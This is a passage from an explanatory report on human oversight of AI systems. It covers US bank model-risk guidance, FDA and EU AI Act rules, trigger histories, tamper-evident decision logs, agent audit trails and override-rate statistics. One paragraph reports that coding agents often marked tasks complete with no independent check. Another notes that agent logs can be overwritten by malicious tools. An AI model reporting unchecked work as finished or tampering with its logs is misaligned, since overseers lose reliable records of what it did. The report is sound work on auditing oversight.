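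The regulators also made the guidance weaker and narrower. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it covers a bank's statistical fraud score but not a generative chatbot that answers customers. A footnote leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems through their own risk management.

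The regulators gave several reasons. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and notes that practices suited to one bank may be ineffective at another. The OCC (2026) also said in a press release that it wanted to reduce "unnecessary burden". Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. The law firm Davis Polk likewise says examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law.

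*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing careful work with language models, but objects that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. It also warns banks that examiners will still ask how they monitor and test these systems. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, wanted SR 11-7 repealed, while senior model risk executives at US banks wanted consistent supervision, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* on the trade site Risk.net. After the change, one such executive said everybody was in "mass confusion", according to the same site's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*.

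The value of the remaining power to act depends on supervisors' willingness to use it. Federal Reserve governor Barr warned in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026) that supervision was weakening in general. He pointed out that at the largest banks the number of "matters requiring attention", formal notices to fix a problem, had fallen by the end of 2025 to roughly half its 2024 level. He wasn't discussing models, and the decline came before SR 26-2, so it can't show the new guidance's effect. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also issued a final rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice" (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026), and that definition now matters a good deal to a bank that ignores its own thresholds.

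Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap that SR 26-2 left. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework that its examiners can use to evaluate generative and agentic systems. The framework rates a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

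According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may, under the framework, write down before deployment the circumstances that could require human review or suspension. It may also set thresholds and routes for escalation, watch for rare events that could do serious harm as well as tracking average performance, and test whether it can suspend the system and keep operating. The law firm stresses that none of these steps is an enforceable requirement.

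Examiners now put less pressure on US banks to keep strict thresholds, so a bank's written limits give an outsider slightly better evidence than before that its oversight works. Some of those thresholds, though, will be left over from SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk.

### Medical devices and EU law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve in advance how a medical device may change. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes updating AI software slow. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application each time.

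Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan for modifying a device describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and the way updates reach users. For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. If the new version detects 88%, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

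The manufacturer's plan is more exact than anything in SR 26-2, because the manufacturer commits to pass marks before it sees the results. But the plan mainly governs when a new version may go into use, and it doesn't necessarily set when a hospital must stop using the old one. The 2022 law does let the FDA require a plan to include notification if the device fails to work as intended.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to pause. Under Article 26, deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions when monitoring it. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If they have reason to think the system breaks the Act's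 requirements, they must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

Once they apply, these duties will specify an action and a rough deadline, but no measure, limit or minimum sample. Two agencies could look at the same fall from 30% to 14% and disagree about whether it gives them "reason to think" that claimants' rights are at risk. An agency can settle most of that argument beforehand by writing its own trigger. Otherwise, it could discuss the figures for months. A separate rule requires US federal agencies to discontinue certain AI uses that fail minimum requirements.

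The AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Reading a trigger's history

A well-written criterion for pausing or retraining a system shows that somebody thought about failure. To find out whether the organisation follows it, an outsider should ask for a record of every time the criterion was met, including when nobody acted. Each entry should give the measured value, the dates staff calculated it and responded, the cause they found, what they did, and the evidence they used to decide that the system could resume.

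Patterns across entries are often more informative than any single entry. Five retrainings in a year with no recorded cause suggest that the vendor is not fixing the underlying problem, which is perhaps a broken data file. A long series of waivers (recorded decisions to exempt a system from a requirement) suggests either that the limit is too strict or that nobody wants to enforce it. The history of the limit is also worth requesting. If a committee raised it from 8% to 10% in the same week that the error rate reached 8.4%, the minutes should contain a strong justification for the change.

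A trigger that has never fired is harder to interpret. The system may work well, the limit may be so loose that only a catastrophe would reach it, or the data team may have stopped calculating the figure. The expected number of false alarms helps distinguish these cases. Suppose an organisation has 20 stable systems, each with the payslip tool's 8.3% weekly limit and number of checked cases. Chance alone should produce about 1.4 alarms a year in total, and about one year in four would have none. A year without alarms is therefore weak evidence of neglect. If all 20 used the sensitive cumulative chart, chance should produce about 14 alarms a year. If none were logged, someone had almost certainly stopped keeping the charts or was leaving alarms out.

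An auditor can also recalculate a few months of readings from the original check sheets. If the figures came close to the limit several times and staff commented on them, the fact that the trigger never fired is reassuring. If nobody can produce the figures, the trigger could not have fired.

The most direct test is a drill in which the organisation replays data from a known bad period, or deliberately corrupted data, through a copy of the system and its monitoring, without telling the staff who receive the alarms. The auditor times how long the alarm takes to reach the named person and how long that person takes to give the order to stop. A drill can't show that a manager would give the same order while a minister was demanding results, but it can reveal faults such as an alarm that goes to someone who has left the agency.

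## Central records of overrides and review decisions

A trigger's history covers only the occasions when a measure crossed its limit. Most oversight happens between those occasions, in thousands of small decisions, such as whether a case handler removes a claim from the fraud tool's list. An outsider can study those decisions only if the agency recorded them at the time and kept the records in one searchable place.

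### Logs, case decisions and system decisions

The fraud tool has three kinds of record. System logs are written automatically by the software and contain the claim number, score, model version, time and any error messages. Case decisions record what handlers did with each recommendation, including every override. System decisions record approvals, refusals, waivers and pauses that apply to the whole tool, with their reasons and conditions.

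These records are often kept in different places. The logs may be with the vendor, the case decisions in the claims software, and the approvals in somebody's inbox. A single complaint can involve all three. Suppose a claimant says the agency investigated her because of a version of the system that the committee had approved only for a trial. The log shows which version scored her claim, the case decision shows who opened the investigation, and the minutes show what the committee had allowed.

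*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was live, what instructions it was running on, who approved it, and whether anybody had applied an emergency fix. At many organisations, investigators would have to piece this together from configuration files, software logs and email threads. The paper proposes recording approvals and waivers in the same time-ordered record as technical events, with shared identifiers for each model, dataset and deployment. Software could then check rules that otherwise depend on somebody's memory, such as requiring approval before a version goes live. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program to show that this is feasible, but they leave it to later studies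 to test whether such records change people's behaviour.

### A complete entry and a defective one

Here is a full record of one case decision at the benefits agency.

| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 26-118204 | Links the decision to the claimant's file, letters and payments |
| System version | Ranking model 3.2 | A retrained model may score the same claim differently |
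| Input | Household of two; income €4,150 a month, from the tax office's file of 6 March | Shows whether the tool worked from wrong data |
| Output | Rank 412 of 40,000: investigate | Shows what the handler agreed or disagreed with |
| On the handler's screen | Rank, income, and the message "income above limit"; payslips one click away | Shows what she could have known |
| Opened and decided | 9 March 2026, 10:42 and 11:09 | Fixes the order of events and the most time she can have spent |
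| Decision | Override: struck off the list | Separates disagreement from an investigation that found nothing |
| Reason | Code D2, source data wrong. "Payslips show €1,450 a month. Tax file counts a yearly bonus as monthly pay." | Analysts can count the code, and an auditor can check the note |
| Reviewer | Handler 0417, authorised to strike off claims | Shows who decided, and with what authority |
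| Still reversible? | Yes: the agency had not stopped the payment or written to the claimant | Shows whether the review could still prevent harm |
| Later outcome | 15 June 2026: a random check of struck-off claims found no irregularity | Shows whether she was right |

A defective record of the same decision might read:

> Claim 26-118204: reviewed, approved.

The entry "Approved" could mean that the handler approved the payment or the investigation, which are opposite results for the claimant. The entry would be the same whether she spent 27 minutes on the payslips or never opened the file. Nobody could use it to connect her decision with the error in the tax data.

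An agency can fill some of these gaps afterwards. It may still find the version in the vendor's logs, and it can check the payroll system to see who was on duty. But what was on the screen and whether the decision could still be reversed are harder to recover. If the vendor redesigns the screen in April, nobody can work out in September how many clicks away the payslips were. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a thread on a European Commission forum, asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw before overriding an AI recommendation. One commenter points out that such facts exist only at the moment of decision, so somebody has to capture them then.

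Reversibility is easy to leave out of the record because it seems obvious at the time. If the tool had stopped the claimant's payment on 2 March and she had missed her rent by 9 March, the same careful override would have come too late to help her pay on time.

The agency should record the later outcome in a new entry linked to the original, so that the original still shows what the handler knew at the time. It should also record the decisions in which handlers agreed with the tool, since it needs them to calculate an override rate.

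### What becomes visible in one place

Suppose the agency's handlers work in 15 local offices, and each office normally records about one D2 override a month. In March every office records three. An office would record three or more by chance in about 8% of months, so no local manager has much reason to worry. But the agency's total is 45 overrides, when it is normally about 15. If the cases are independent, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in a billion months, so anyone who saw the combined figures would call the tax office.

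A central record can also reveal failures that recur in different use cases. The housing-aid team might use the same vendor's software as the fraud unit and spend May correcting the same incomes by hand, unaware that the fraud unit found the fault in March. If the record named the software and its version, the AI office could connect the two teams' problems.

Waivers are another good reason to keep central records. For example, the committee might let the fraud tool run for three months without a comparison of error rates across groups of claimants because the data isn't ready. If the waiver is recorded only in the minutes, nobody is responsible for following it up, and the tool may still be running without the comparison two years later. If a central record includes each waiver's end date, one search finds every waiver that has expired. US federal agencies must track their waivers centrally.

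Centralising records requires every office to use the same identifiers and reason codes, but not a single database. If one office files wrong incomes under "source data wrong" and another under "other", the pattern is hard to see even if both keep complete records. Vendors may also refuse to hand over raw logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signed reference that lets a vendor show that a particular log entry exists and hasn't changed, without revealing its contents.

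### What the record costs

The entry above records a household's income and the agency's suspicion of fraud, although the claimant had done nothing wrong. At 1,000 files a month, the record gains 12,000 such entries a year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns, in the context of AI agents, that a complete log becomes a high-value target for attackers. The usual remedy is to keep codes and times in the central record and leave the payslips in the claim file, where fewer people can open them.

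Handlers have privacy interests too. A manager could rank staff by speed using the same recorded times that let an outsider see how long a review took, and a handler who thinks her manager is timing her will probably hurry. Ojewale and colleagues caution against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and say that each use of the logs should itself be logged. The agency could identify handlers by code and let only the AI office match codes to names, for instance when a claimant appeals.

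Records also create legal exposure. If the agency logged 45 wrong incomes in March and did nothing until July, a claimant's lawyer can show that it had the information. A cautious legal department may therefore tell handlers to write less. But the agency would still be exposed, because the claimant may have records too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a customer who had kept a screenshot of its chatbot giving him wrong information about bereavement fares. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* uses the case to illustrate why it is useful to record who relied on whom when a person and an AI system interact. The dispute was about whether the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, not about missing logs. Still, a company with no copy of the conversation would have had little evidence to challenge the screenshot.

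The record becomes less useful as evidence mainly because reviewers start writing with later readers in mind. A handler who expects a judge to read her notes learns to use safe phrases such as "all documentation duly considered", and after a year the record may contain that phrase 3,000 times. Copied phrases are easy to spot, but a language model can now write a different, plausible reason for every claim in seconds, so varied prose is no longer much of a sign that somebody read the files. Asking reviewers for a checkable fact works better than asking for a justification. For example, an auditor can check the answer to "Which document did you rely on?"

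### Making records hard to alter

An agency may want to alter its record of a decision that later proves embarrassing. Append-only storage prevents this by letting users add entries but not change or delete them, so a correction must be a new entry that refers to the old one. However, an administrator may be able to switch this restriction off.

A hash chain makes such tampering detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and the function's designers meant it to be infeasible to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

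fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* combined with the fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If somebody changes entry 500 from "investigate" to "strike off", its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. If the forger replaces the stored fingerprint too, entry 501's no longer matches, because it depended on the original. An auditor finds the break by recalculating the chain from the start. A prototype by Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, checked about 126,000 entries a second, so checking the agency's 40,000 monthly scores would take about a third of a second.

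If only the agency holds the chain, somebody who controls the whole file can change entry 500 and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last 20 entries, and the chain will still be consistent. The defence is to leave fingerprints with somebody else, which engineers call anchoring. The agency could send the latest fingerprint to the national audit office every evening. Its 64 characters reveal nothing about claimants, but any later change to the entries it covers would produce a mismatch.

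Data protection law can require the agency to delete a claimant's details, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the details in a separate file and put only their fingerprint in the chain, so that the agency can delete the details and leave the chain intact. The agency should add a random string to the details before computing the fingerprint, and delete that string along with the details. Otherwise anyone could try every plausible income until one produced the same fingerprint.

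None of this ensures that an entry is true. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records for AI agents and states that a valid signature shows that an authorised signer produced the record and nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or accurate. If a handler strikes off a claim without opening the file and enters "source data wrong" as the reason, the chain will preserve that false reason.

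An outsider can test for some of the problems the chain doesn't detect. If the tool recommended 1,000 investigations in March and the record contains only 962 decisions, the agency should be able to account for each of the missing 38. The evening fingerprints also expose backdating. If an entry dated 9 March is missing from the version of the chain that the audit office could verify on 1 June but appears in the 2 June version, somebody wrote it nearly three months late. Testing whether the handler's reason was honest requires re-performance.

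### What EU law requires

The AI Act's logging rules mostly concern system logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. This duty, like the others for high-risk systems, does not apply yet.

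The Act sets minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such list for the benefits tool, so its logs could satisfy Article 12 without naming any case handler.

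Technical standards may fill in the details. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. Its contents page lists sections on choosing which events to log and on storage, protection and privacy, but the only heading for the people who review results is in the part on biometric identification. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Commission asked the standards bodies only to cover the elements of Article 12, so the standard may not go much further than the law.

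Providers and deployers must both keep logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's Article 26 page gives the one for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months would be hard to call appropriate for benefits claims, because people can appeal the decisions. If the tool ranks a claim on 9 March, the investigation ends in July and the appeal comes up in November, an agency that kept to the minimum could have deleted the score in September. Mahale notes that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a general description of the system may be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did in any one person's case.

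Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Mahale reads this right as having applied since 2 August 2026, about sixteen months before anyone has a duty under the Act to keep the logs. An agency could explain its decision on claim 26-118204 from the case record above, but not from a record containing only "reviewed, approved".

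Even complete logs do not show that oversight took place, because the Act treats human oversight as a separate duty. A bare log may meet part of the recording duty, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that it may still fail to show that effective oversight was possible.

### AI agents and the step a person approved

A ranking tool produces one output per claim, so it is clear what the handler decided about. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one partly based on what it has found so far. Suppose the agency replaces its ranking tool with an agent that looks up tax records, compares bank statements, searches the company register, writes to the claimant and stops the payment. The agent takes 60 steps per claim, and at the end a handler clicks "approve". If at step 12 the agent pulled the tax record of another man with the claimant's name, it isn't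 obvious whether the handler approved that too.

She can't approve every step. With 1,000 claims a month, that would take 60,000 approvals, and the 500 hours handlers now spend reading files would allow 30 seconds for each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every action to a person would comply with the wording of the oversight rule but defeat its purpose. It suggests pausing the agent before high-risk actions, showing the reviewer the relevant steps so far, and logging the decision. If only the letter and the stopped payment need approval, handlers have 15 minutes for each.

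Even when a handler approves the last consequential action, an earlier step may be responsible for the outcome, as Mahale shows with a simulated four-step agent. One step retrieves information, a later one acts on it and copies it correctly 90% of the time, and the other two have no effect on the result. Mahale compared two ways of finding the step responsible for an outcome. The first looks for the last step at which the outcome could still have changed, and it picked the acting step in all 60 runs. The second reruns each step while holding the randomness in later steps fixed, then looks for the largest effect, and it picked the retrieval step in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible. At the agency, the acting step is stopping the payment and the retrieval step is fetching the wrong man's tax record, so a handler who approved stopping the payment may never have seen the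 retrieval.

The most workable approach is probably to attach the reviewer's decision to one exact action, such as "stop payment on claim 26-118204 from 1 April", and to store with it a list of the earlier steps that were on the reviewer's screen at the time of approval. If the agent later changes the date or the claim number, it needs a new approval. Kainan and Hershman instead attach the record to the outcome of the whole process, such as a finished change to a program or a closed support ticket, and link it to every agent session that contributed, which makes the outcome easier to trace to its sources. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but leaves the reviewer optional, so an outsider can't tell from the owner's name whether a person looked at the work.

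Current agent logs often can't support either approach. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing logs through software that checks whether events happened in a permitted order, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The software therefore couldn't check a rule such as "no payment before a person approves", and could only flag risky types of action. The paper also reports that, on a collection of failures by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

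Khan and Kumar K S looked at 45 real sessions with coding agents from April to October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and being marked complete. An agent's own report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence, though much of that work may have been fine and 45 sessions are a small sample. In 40 of 3,548 cases, the agent asked to change a file and the change never went through, so a log of requests would list changes that didn't happen. The raw logs of 16 of the 45 sessions also contained text resembling passwords or access keys, which is a good reason not to copy those logs in full into a central record.

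Where the log is stored matters more for an agent than for a ranking tool, because an agent may be able to reach it. Most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Kainan and Hershman would keep both the log and the signing key out of the agent's reach. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it, so the delay need not be a problem.

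When several agents share a task, no single log may contain the whole decision, a problem that *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls "decision diffusion". Matching logs by time is a poor way to reconstruct the decision. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session had reused files from the other, typically more than a week later. A rule that looked for sessions within ten minutes of each other found only six of those pairs. Agents therefore need to pass along a shared case number, and someone has to make sure they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this responsibility to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. At the benefits agency, that might well be the vendor, in which case the contract should make the vendor responsible and give the agency access to the combined record.

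## What override rates show about human review

The override rate is the share of reviewed AI outputs that human reviewers override. An organisation that keeps its review decisions in one place can find this rate with a single search. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the rate can't show whether the reviewers are any good.

Suppose the benefits agency's housing-aid team uses a tool to determine whether each applicant's household income is below the limit. The tool gets 50 of every 1,000 applications wrong. Two reviewers each check 1,000 of its answers and override 50.

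| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong answers | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides of right answers | 10 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 90 |

Because each question has only two possible answers, overriding a right answer creates an error. A misses 10 of the tool's errors and adds 10 of her own, while B misses 45 and adds 45. The agency would make 40 fewer mistakes using the tool's answers unchecked than having B review them.

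### Catch rate and false-override rate

The catch rate is the share of the AI system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. It is 80% for A (40 of 50) and 10% for B (5 of 50). The false-override rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers override, which is about 1.1% for A (10 of 950) and 4.7% for B (45 of 950). If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, then

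override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different values of *c* and *f* can produce the same total. In yes-or-no cases, review removes more errors than it adds only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. When the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate. A's catch rate is 76 times its false-override rate, and B's is about twice its false-override rate.

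This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose a new version of the tool gets only 10 applications in 1,000 wrong, and A reviews as well as before. She catches 8 of the 10 errors but overrides about 10 right answers, so about 12 errors remain, compared with 10 without review. Her review might still be worth having. If the 8 errors she catches would each have left a family without housing aid, and her own mistakes mostly mean paying a little too much, the count of errors understates the value of her review.

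Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among mostly ordinary cases. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her readiness to override. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Someone who overrides at random scores 0. B scores about 0.4 and A about 3.1.

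Suppose a manager worries that B is rubber-stamping and tells her to override more often. If her ability stays the same and she starts overriding 20% of the right answers, the theory predicts that she will catch about 33% of the wrong ones. She would then correct 16 of the tool's errors and add 190, leaving 224 mistakes instead of 90. Her override rate would be about 21%, which might look like evidence that she is exercising independent judgment.

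### Testing reviewers with known answers

Nobody can work out either rate without knowing which outputs were wrong. One solution is to place seeded cases, which have known right answers, among the real ones. Airports have done this for years, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. The agency could add applications that the tool got wrong and count how many its reviewers correct.

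A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Few reviewers could work through 200 seeded cases in a reasonable time, so a small agency would do better to pool its reviewers' results and judge the review process as a whole than to rank its staff.

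Seeded cases can also make reviewers look better than they are. An invented household has no earlier letters or payments on file, so experienced staff may spot it at once. The agency can avoid this by reusing real, closed applications. The proportion of errors matters too. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A training exercise in which half the tool's answers are wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in everyday work.

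A more basic limit is that the agency can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. Before the tax office's file began counting yearly bonuses as monthly pay, nobody would have planted that error.

The other solution is to have a second person judge a random sample of real cases. Of the 950 answers that A accepted, 10 were wrong, while B accepted 45 wrong ones. A random 200 of each reviewer's accepted answers should contain about 2 errors for A and 9 for B. A sample of their overrides would show a larger difference, since four in five of A's were right, compared with one in ten of B's. The second person shouldn't see the tool's answer, because she might defer to it as the first reviewer did. This check finds errors that nobody predicted, but it takes skilled staff time and relies on the second person being right.

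### Time per case

An outsider who can't run such tests can still learn something from recorded review times. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a review system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

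The doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but the average review time limits how many. If they had spent all their time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only one claim in 250. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details and did not answer questions about the numbers.

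Very short review times are strong evidence that nobody read the file, though some applications need only a few seconds, such as one from a household with no income. Long times are weak evidence that somebody did read it, because a handler can open an application, go to lunch, and approve it when she returns.

Targets can also distort review times. According to a later ProPublica story, reposted by the doctors' advocacy group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. A doctor at the company recalled colleagues telling her that four minutes was too short to do a good job. If most reviews end just before a target time, the target probably determines how long they take.

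### Disagreement, trends and appeals

Differences between reviewers' override rates are informative if the agency assigns cases at random. When the average is 50 overrides per 1,000 cases, about 95% of reviewers should fall between 36 and 64 if only chance separates them. A reviewer with 5 or 120 is reviewing cases differently from her colleagues, though she may be the only one reviewing them well.

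A and B would not stand out in such a comparison, since they override equally often. But if the agency gave them the same 1,000 applications, they could agree on at most 15 overrides, made up of the 5 errors B caught and the 10 right answers A overrode. Each would have accepted at least 35 of the 50 answers the other overrode. The agency would then know that at least one of them was performing badly, though not yet which one. Agreement is less informative, because two reviewers who approve everything also agree perfectly.

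A change in the override rate over time is just as hard to interpret. Suppose A's rate falls from 5% to 3%, or 30 overrides per 1,000 cases. The vendor may have halved the tool's errors from 50 to 25. She then corrects 20 of the 25 and overrides 10 right answers, so 15 final decisions are wrong. Or she may have grown tired and begun to catch only 40% of the errors instead of 80%. She then corrects 20 of 50 and again overrides 10 right answers, so 40 final decisions are wrong. Seeded cases would distinguish the two explanations by showing what share of errors she catches.

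Appeals bring in a judgment from outside the original review, but few people make them. PBS News Hour cited federal data showing that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a denial from its batch system, according to an internal document seen by ProPublica. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants appeal to the agency and 30 win. The agency can't conclude that 60% of its rejections were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or that only 3% were, since many of the other 950 may have given up. Appeals also reveal very few errors in the applicant's favour, because people don't appeal against money paid to them by mistake.

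Override rates can depend on who hears the appeal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If Cigna had counted only reversals by its own staff, it would have listed his denial as correct.

### What happened when officials overrode a score

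Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. It uses 15 factors to sort people into four risk levels. An officer who disagrees with the assigned level can choose another if a supervisor approves. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the assigned level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of the overrides raised the person's risk level.

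The researchers then checked who had a new arrest within two years. They measured how well the risk levels predicted this using AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Randomly assigned levels would score 0.5. Among the 27,480 people whose level officers changed, the original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56.

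Much of that decline came from a policy on sex offences rather than from officers' judgment of individuals. The policy let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence, and they moved 93% of this group to the highest level. With nearly everyone at one level, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. When officers used their own discretion, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Some overrides may have been better than they look. Closer supervision could have prevented arrests, which would make a correct override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the changed levels, but the two rates had to match because both sets of levels describe the same people. An officer might also raise somebody's level to prevent a rare and serious crime, while the study counted any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour. Even so, the score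 is meant to predict arrests, and the officers' discretionary changes did not make the levels better at that.

The officers' stated reasons suggest why. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, covered 58,524 people under the same system. Officers cited substance abuse in 35% of discretionary overrides and criminal history in 11%. The score already includes both, so an officer who raises a risk level for either reason counts the same fact twice. Reason codes can also be wrong. Of the 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, 45% in fact rested on one of the policy grounds.

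Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. It labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. A software fault then fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

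Screeners overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, on 34% of all the calls that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the calls they investigated, more than half of the underrated ones led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others.

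Screeners rejected a third of "mandatory" labels, yet their decisions followed the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. An outsider who saw only the override rate might have thought they were ignoring the tool. The evidence is limited because most of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong, and because the researchers judged errors against what the tool should have displayed, not against what was best for the child. A screener could have had a good reason to investigate a call even if its label was mistaken.

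De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could consult the original records as well as the call, and that they had learned the job before the tool arrived. They leave open whether newer staff would do as well. The contrast with the probation officers suggests that overrides help when the reviewer has information that the tool lacks or has got wrong, and do harm when she reweighs facts that the tool has already counted. An auditor can look for this difference in the reasons that reviewers record for their overrides.

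### Automation bias and how to reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully as a result. A reviewer may act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast it with algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes start rejecting its good advice too. Reviewer B could be showing both, since she accepts most of the tool's wrong answers and overrides some of its right ones.

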